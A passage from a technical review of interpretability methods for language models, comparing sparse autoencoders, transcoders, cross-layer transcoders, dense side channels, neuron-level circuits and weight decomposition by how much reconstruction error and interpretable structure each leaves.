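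The same study fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. With 32 active features, its coefficients give roughly

FVU ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows.

| Features | First term | Constant term | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
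| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Halving the first term takes about 71 times as many features. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 makes the first term fall faster, but lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

The remaining error can make a model's predictions much worse. Inserting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the "loss recovered" measure, with zero ablation as the baseline.

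Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) report evidence of a similar limit in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained SAEs with 32 features active at once on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. Explained variance rose from 0.653 with 16,000 features to 0.720 with 128,000, or about 2–3 percentage points per doubling. Their fitted formula levels off at 0.760, which would leave 24% of the variance unexplained. An SAE with only 32,000 features but about 100 active at once reached 0.763. It also used a different activation function, but most of the gain probably came from the extra active features.

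These limits are extrapolations from the SAEs that researchers have trained. They can't hold at every width, since an infinitely wide SAE would have no error, but they suggest that widening an SAE within any practical range will leave a substantial error.

Curved structure in the activations may be part of the reason. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate a constant term at only six layers, because the other layers had SAEs of too few widths. Within each model, the constant was higher at layers where the activations formed a more curved, higher-dimensional surface.

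Six layers are weak evidence, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension varied separately. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. However, the largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, so the experiment doesn't show that the error would remain in a much larger one.

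A large dictionary may also contain fewer useful features than its size suggests. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that only 12 million of the 34 million features in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were in use. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how an SAE could also use so many of its own features to cover one curved surface that it learns far fewer of the model's features than it has room for.

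Training data can also limit which features an SAE learns. If a feature has probability p of appearing on any token, and tokens are independent, a sample of U tokens will lack it with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 40 million. Yet Koriagin and colleagues found that 40 million different tokens, repeated 16 times, were enough for the explained variance of a 32,000-feature SAE to level off. Repetition can't add a feature that the sample lacks, so an SAE trained this way may miss rare features that are part of a particular circuit.

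### What do transcoders and skip connections change?

Transcoders are designed to make it easier to trace effects through an MLP. Suppose an SAE feature before the MLP adds z to the input of a neuron that outputs max(0, z + r − 3), where r is the input from everything else. If z is 2 and r is 0, the neuron is off, and a small change in z has no effect. If r is 2, the neuron is on, and the same change passes through in full. A later SAE feature can depend on thousands of such neurons, so the earlier feature's effect on it varies from prompt to prompt.

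When transcoder features replace these neurons, an earlier feature's effect on a later one is always the earlier feature's activity times a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues extend this to features at different tokens, where an attention head multiplies the earlier feature's direction by a fixed matrix and by the amount of attention between the two tokens. The nonlinearity remains, but it affects only whether each feature passes its threshold.

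Making the edges linear doesn't reduce the error. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders preserved the predictions of GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models about as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, or better. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. They trained both with a learning rate chosen for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

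For circuits, the location of an error may matter more than its size. Removing SAE errors from the residual stream ruined performance on verb agreement. A transcoder, by contrast, approximates only what one MLP adds to the stream and leaves the rest unchanged.

Sparse features are also an inefficient way to represent the parts of an MLP that are nearly linear. Suppose an MLP computes 0.5x + max(0, x − 3) for a single number x. A transcoder needs one feature that fires on every positive input and another for every negative input, just to represent 0.5x. A skip transcoder adds a learned matrix S that acts directly on the MLP's input:

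output = (sum of active features) + Sx

In this example S is 0.5, and one feature that fires above 3 produces the rest of the output. The edges stay linear because an earlier feature's direction d reaches later features as d + Sd. The skip term could also improve the transcoder's slopes, because S can respond to a change in any direction, although it responds the same way on every prompt.

It is less clear that skip terms capture anything the model needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested one in a replacement model for Gemma 3 4B, built from the MLPs' most active neurons instead of transcoder features. The skip term lowered the fraction of unexplained variance but did not bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. Transcoders might behave differently, but the result suggests that some of the variance a skip term explains has little effect on the output. An attribution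 graph would still count influence through the skip term as explained, even though no feature describes what the term does.

### Are cross-layer transcoders better than per-layer ones?

Per-layer transcoders often produce a chain of similar features where a CLT uses only one, as with the Copenhagen features described earlier. These chains may arise because activations tend to grow in length as they pass through the model. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 10. If the activation's length later doubles, normalisation halves the feature's share unless other layers write the same information again.

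For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Shorter paths give errors fewer chances to enter. This may also account for the replacement scores on the "telephone" prompt, which were 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders, even though completeness was nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78). Using completeness as the explained share in the decay rule, with the path lengths from the Zagreb prompt, gives

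0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

These values are close to the replacement scores. The figures come from two different prompts, so the match is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the CLT's advantage coming mostly from having fewer steps. Across their test passages, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other methodological change, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

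A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip steps that the model actually takes, as well as merge repeated ones, so its paths may be shorter than the model's own. The replacement score can rise in both cases. A per-layer graph of the same prompt may reveal a skipped step, which the researcher can then test in the original model.

Perturbation tests on 18L didn't clearly favour either design. Both matched the direction of the model's responses about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster over later layers. The two designs also performed very similarly in an image model, according to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). Both stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced the MLPs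 at every layer for all tokens.

CLTs also have more parameters than per-layer transcoders, because each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip. Even with the same amount of training compute, they found that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better, depending on the measure, because CLTs needed far fewer features.

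### Does a dense side channel explain anything?

Some activity, such as a weak signal that is present on every token, may not suit sparse features at any dictionary size. In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, proposed a separate channel for such activity:

x̂ = (sum of active features) + UVx

The matrix V reduces the activation to r numbers, and U turns these back into a vector of the original length. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, r is 24.

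The channel reduced the number of dense features by up to 84%, and the remaining features became better at identifying known concepts. The model depends heavily on what the channel absorbs. Removing it multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions with the most variance multiplied the loss by 2.8.

In a circuit, the channel would improve on an error node in one respect. A researcher can trace the channel's inputs, because its output is a linear function of the activation x. The channel contributes w·UVx to a later feature with encoder direction w, and this amount divides exactly among the earlier features and errors that make up x.

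But the channel's 24 numbers don't have individual meanings. Multiplying V by any invertible 24 × 24 matrix, and U by its inverse, changes the numbers but not the output. Reconstruction alone therefore can't determine which 24 directions a person should try to name. Suppose errors supply 20% of a later feature's input, and the channel captures three quarters of that. The share that counts as explained could rise from 80% to 95%, although nobody understands the feature any better. Reporting the channel's share separately would be more informative.

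Deng and colleagues argue that the absorbed part is meaningful. Removing it reduced accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while ablating 2,048 topic-related sparse features made almost no difference. This is suggestive, but removing the absorbed part also multiplies the loss by 7.5, which could disrupt almost any task. It may therefore not contain mainly topic information.

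A side channel may also leave most of the error. It mainly absorbs the directions with the most variance and a few outlier dimensions. When Delisle and Tan handled the single dominant direction separately, the rest of the error barely fell in most of their models. A channel with 24 dimensions could reduce the error more, but having fewer dense features doesn't guarantee smaller error nodes.

### Training on the model's predictions

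The methods above mostly minimise squared error, whether or not later layers use what the dictionary reconstructs. End-to-end SAE training instead replaces x with x̂, runs the rest of the model, and minimises the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses two versions of this objective as baselines, one comparing predictions at the tokens with replaced activations and the other at the tokens that follow.

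Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that can represent just one of them will keep the first if it minimises squared error, which gives an FVU of about 0.01 but ruins the predictions. If it minimises KL, it will keep the second, which gives an FVU of about 0.99 but leaves the predictions unchanged. A circuit built from the KL-trained SAE would therefore have much larger error terms, but they would affect the predictions much less.

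The danger is that the features produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. If a researcher trains transcoders for every layer together, the later ones can learn to correct the earlier ones' errors, so the final prediction is right even though the intermediate activations are wrong.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, add other losses that discourage this. They study how a reasoning model differs from the base model it was fine-tuned from. At each layer, their replacement model runs the base model's MLP alongside a transcoder that learns only the difference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the final predictions of the replacement and the reasoning model, and the squared error of the activations at every layer. It also uses a "bridging" loss, computed by passing the replacement's activations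 through the remaining layers of the reasoning model, and the reasoning model's activations through those of the replacement. This loss would be high for a layer whose mistakes only the replacement's later layers could correct.

For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the replacement model with about 10 active features had a different top token from the original 9.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the transcoders. Retraining the MLPs themselves reduced the rate only to 8.5%, so the sparse features did nearly as well as ordinary weights. When Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the layers, the predictions were always closer to the original model's than when they replaced all of them, which is good evidence that later layers weren't hiding earlier mistakes.

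The task that produced agreement of about 91% was much easier than the one on which the largest CLT achieved 50% for 18L. The base model's MLPs still did most of the computation, and even the unmodified base model agreed with the reasoning model 61% of the time.

The circuit results have the same limitation. Hu and colleagues traced the reasoning model's tendency to write words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the transcoder features. Removing these features shortened the model's responses by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. But this tendency also depended largely on computation in the base model, which the features don't capture.

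Training an ordinary SAE first and then fine-tuning it briefly with a KL loss takes less compute. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned only the decoder, which can change a feature's output direction but not when the feature fires. This could correct shrinkage or slightly wrong directions, but it can't recover a missing feature.

Features trained to preserve a model's predictions may also work well only under the conditions used in training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared end-to-end transcoders with their own method, which breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. In a four-layer language model, the end-to-end transcoders were less robust when the evaluation differed from the training set-up. This could be a problem for circuit tests, which often remove features in combinations that never occurred during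 training.

Finally, a researcher can keep the SAE fixed and train the model's later layers to work with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. This could lower the loss without adding any features, but the resulting circuit would describe the adapted model. The original model may still depend on what the SAE leaves out.

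## Can circuits be found without a learned dictionary?

Researchers can also build circuits from parts the model already has, such as its neurons or pieces of its weight matrices. These circuits need no reconstruction, so they have no error nodes. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters did nearly as well as the whole model. But a small circuit still leaves out most of the model, and its units can be hard for people to interpret even though they are taken directly from the model.

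### Why did neuron circuits look so large?

In the original verb-agreement experiments, around 1,500 neurons explained only half of the model's performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives two reasons why such baselines looked bad. Earlier work used the MLP's output, after the second matrix, instead of the neurons between the two matrices. It also estimated effects with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models.

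The choice of which values to build circuits from made the bigger difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP activations (the actual neurons) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. This is probably because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron can have its own function. The output has no such natural units. Each neuron usually changes every number in it, so counting outputs splits one neuron's effect into thousands of small ones.

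### How does RelP assign credit?

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Relevance-based attribution (RelP) closed the remaining gap. Like the simplest gradient method, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's value by a slope, but it calculates the slope in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed and simplifies the nonlinearity inside the MLP.

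In Llama, that nonlinearity is SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at its value on the prompt, so the slope is that value.

| x | SiLU(x) | x × true slope | x × RelP slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |

The curve reaches its lowest point at −1.28, where its true slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input, while RelP attributes all of it.

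Llama's neurons also multiply SiLU(g) by a second number, u. If g is 2 and u is 3, the neuron's value is 5.28. Without a correction, RelP would credit both g and u with 5.28, for a total of twice the neuron's value, so it halves each credit. With this "half rule", the credit at each layer adds up to the right total.

RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in this study took ten. RelP doesn't describe the effect of a small change, since changing x slightly at −1.28 barely affects the output. But the study used RelP only to choose the neurons. It then tested the circuits by ablation in the original model, so a bad choice would have lowered their scores.

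### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to form a circuit with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The study chose them using 300 pairs of prompts for each kind of sentence and tested them on 40 other pairs. Neurons also did well in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when the method used only the original prompts without their altered versions.

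Neuron circuits matched the SAE circuits in this comparison, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes, an advantage they also had in the original experiments.

However, a circuit of MLP neurons leaves the attention heads running. These heads can carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb without appearing in the circuit, so the lack of error nodes doesn't mean the circuit explains everything. SAEs on MLP outputs are the closest comparison, since the test is harder for residual-stream SAEs.

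The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. A circuit built from the 1,000 most important neurons needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

### From Dallas to Austin

The study then traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP found 257 neurons with a large enough effect on the answer. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work with a cross-layer transcoder had found the same groups in a different model.

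Multiplying the neurons in a group by some factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, setting a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal value made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is better evidence than the effects of the large negative multiples described earlier.

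The neuron labels are less precise than the diagram suggests. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". The researchers left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram, and they had excluded another 12 by hand. Although the circuit has no reconstruction error, the explanation leaves out most of the neurons that affected the answer.

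### How much can small groups of neurons explain?

Verb agreement might be unusually easy to find in neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together.

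They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged. On 10.3% of the new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons passed for at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed for 12 or more layers at once.

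The true values could be higher than these figures, because the method looks only at the last token and could miss neurons that work together across positions. Still, the figures suggest that the count of 200 neurons for verb agreement is a poor guide to how many neurons a typical prediction needs.

One of the groups, six neurons spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original predictions. Removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping these six and four more that are active on most text, gave a median of 0.053.

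Shilov and colleagues also removed the six neurons one at a time, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still off, and each removal had almost no effect. The strongest neuron could perform most of the group's function alone, but the others could compensate when it was removed. Using exact units therefore doesn't solve the problem of nodes that can replace one another.

### Training a model to have small circuits

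Another option is to train a model whose parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The matrices start out dense, and the fraction of weights kept gradually falls, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

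To find a circuit, the researchers train an on/off switch for every node to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average value over the training text. The result is the smallest circuit they find that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The edges are the model's nonzero weights, so they don't have to be estimated.

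Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

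A more demanding test of a circuit is to use it to predict the full model's mistakes on new inputs. One circuit for nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens and uses the result as a measure of depth. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake. It also made the opposite mistake, as expected from the circuit, when a code comment contained an unmatched bracket. Correct predictions about new inputs are much stronger evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on the original task.

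Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. Some nodes in the more complex circuits still respond to several unrelated things.

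Circuits found in a sparse model also explain only that model unless something connects it to an ordinary, dense one. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model before each attention and MLP layer. They trained both the sparse model and the bridges to give good predictions when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

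In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. But each bridge between the models is essentially a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Whatever the bridge fails to translate is a reconstruction error, so the problem returns when the goal is to explain an existing model.

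### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides an existing model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. The motivation, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used components that were each as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required by using much simpler components, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a small but complete language model.

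Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far an activation points along one direction and outputs a proportional amount along another. Suppose a weight matrix turns (a, b) into (3a + 0.1b, 2b). One subcomponent could turn (a, b) into (3a, 0), and another could turn it into (0, 2b). The leftover, Δ, would then turn (a, b) into (0.1b, 0).

The subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights, because Δ is defined as the difference. An SAE's error term gives the same guarantee, which is equally uninformative by itself. How well the model works without Δ matters more, so training keeps Δ small and requires the model's predictions to stay about the same when Δ is removed.

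A second network estimates which subcomponents are needed at each token. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. The model's loss shows where the remaining error comes from.

| What the model runs on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
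| Unneeded subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with any estimated importance | 2.94 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The subcomponents reproduce the weights almost perfectly, and most of the error comes from dropping those that seem unnecessary. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The figure for the GPT-4 SAE described earlier, which replaced activations at only one layer, was similar at roughly 10%, but the two models are too different to compare closely.

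The method also requires that unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Without this rule, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every training example and reproduce each output without revealing anything about the model. The rule seems to prevent the splitting that affects transcoders. When the researchers allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

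The decomposition only partly meets this requirement. A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some sensitivity is harmless, because the search can combine tiny effects that would never matter together in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think their method should have more.

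After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A simple search found 14 subcomponents that predicted ">" correctly when everything else was off, but this small circuit was a poor guide to what the model relied on. A search for a circuit that could withstand damaging combinations kept 158. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs in this larger circuit didn't affect the prediction as long as everything outside the circuit was off. In the full model, the same removal reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015.

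In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leave everything else in Δ. For the web-styling language CSS, they found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, with about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. Running on these subcomponents alone, the model stayed fairly close to its original predictions on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but broke down on other languages.

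They also tested a 12-layer model that had memorised two lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model write "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, with almost no effect on other text. The training had not aimed at this result, so it is good evidence that the subcomponents were real. But short memorised phrases are easy cases, and the largest model in this work is only about the size of GPT-2 Small.

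### Does an exact unit have to make sense?

Zero reconstruction error does not mean that a person can understand the units. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

Superposition predicts mixtures like these. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined a dense model trained to imitate a sparse one with eight times as many neurons. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. A good dictionary might recover the simpler sparse units from these mixtures.

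Ratings have generally favoured dictionary features too. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested people on image models and found that they could interpret dictionary features more easily than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that automated ratings of language models have also favoured dictionary features.

Their own results make the gap look smaller. They treated a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units, since the two often mean different things. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as coherent as transcoder features when judged by the passages that activated them most strongly, but clearly less coherent when the test included weaker activations. Weaker activations matter for circuits because a neuron doesn't have to be near its maximum to affect the output.

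Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models studied, these copies often made up around half of all feature activity. Other features can recognize phrases that single neurons rarely do. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. It is less certain whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each phrase.

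Neurons may also be easier to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in these models respond to significantly fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models.

Neurons reproduce an MLP's output exactly only when all of them are included, which is too many to read, so shortening the explanation brings back error. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, those neurons initially reconstructed the MLP's output worse than its average would have. After they trained a linear correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was still much higher. Attribution graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Gemma Scope transcoders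 with 10 to 100 active units.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Existing comparisons mostly measure one side of this trade-off at a time. A fairer comparison would test every method on the same model, prompts and part of the network, and report results both with and without SAE error nodes. It would also have to count everything a circuit depends on: attention heads left running, neurons that are always on, learned corrections and the numbers inside an error vector.

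Ratings should cover the units that appear in circuits, at the strengths they have there. A random sample of a dictionary's features, each shown with its best examples, could make the dictionary look more useful for a particular task than it is, and 23 neurons picked for their clear descriptions could do the same for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend making the neuron baseline fair by keeping about 64 neurons per token and separating positive from negative values. They also suggest focusing on learned features that reappear when the dictionary is retrained. They did no systematic human evaluation, so it is not known how well people understand these neurons.

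The most direct test would be to show people only a circuit's labels and connections and have them predict what the original model will do on new prompts, or after a node is removed. The nested-list circuit passed a test of this kind when it predicted the model's mistakes on long lists. Vague labels would lead to wrong predictions even if the units were exact, and large missing parts would do so even if the labels were clear. Nobody seems to have run this test on neurons, learned features and weight subcomponents from the same model.
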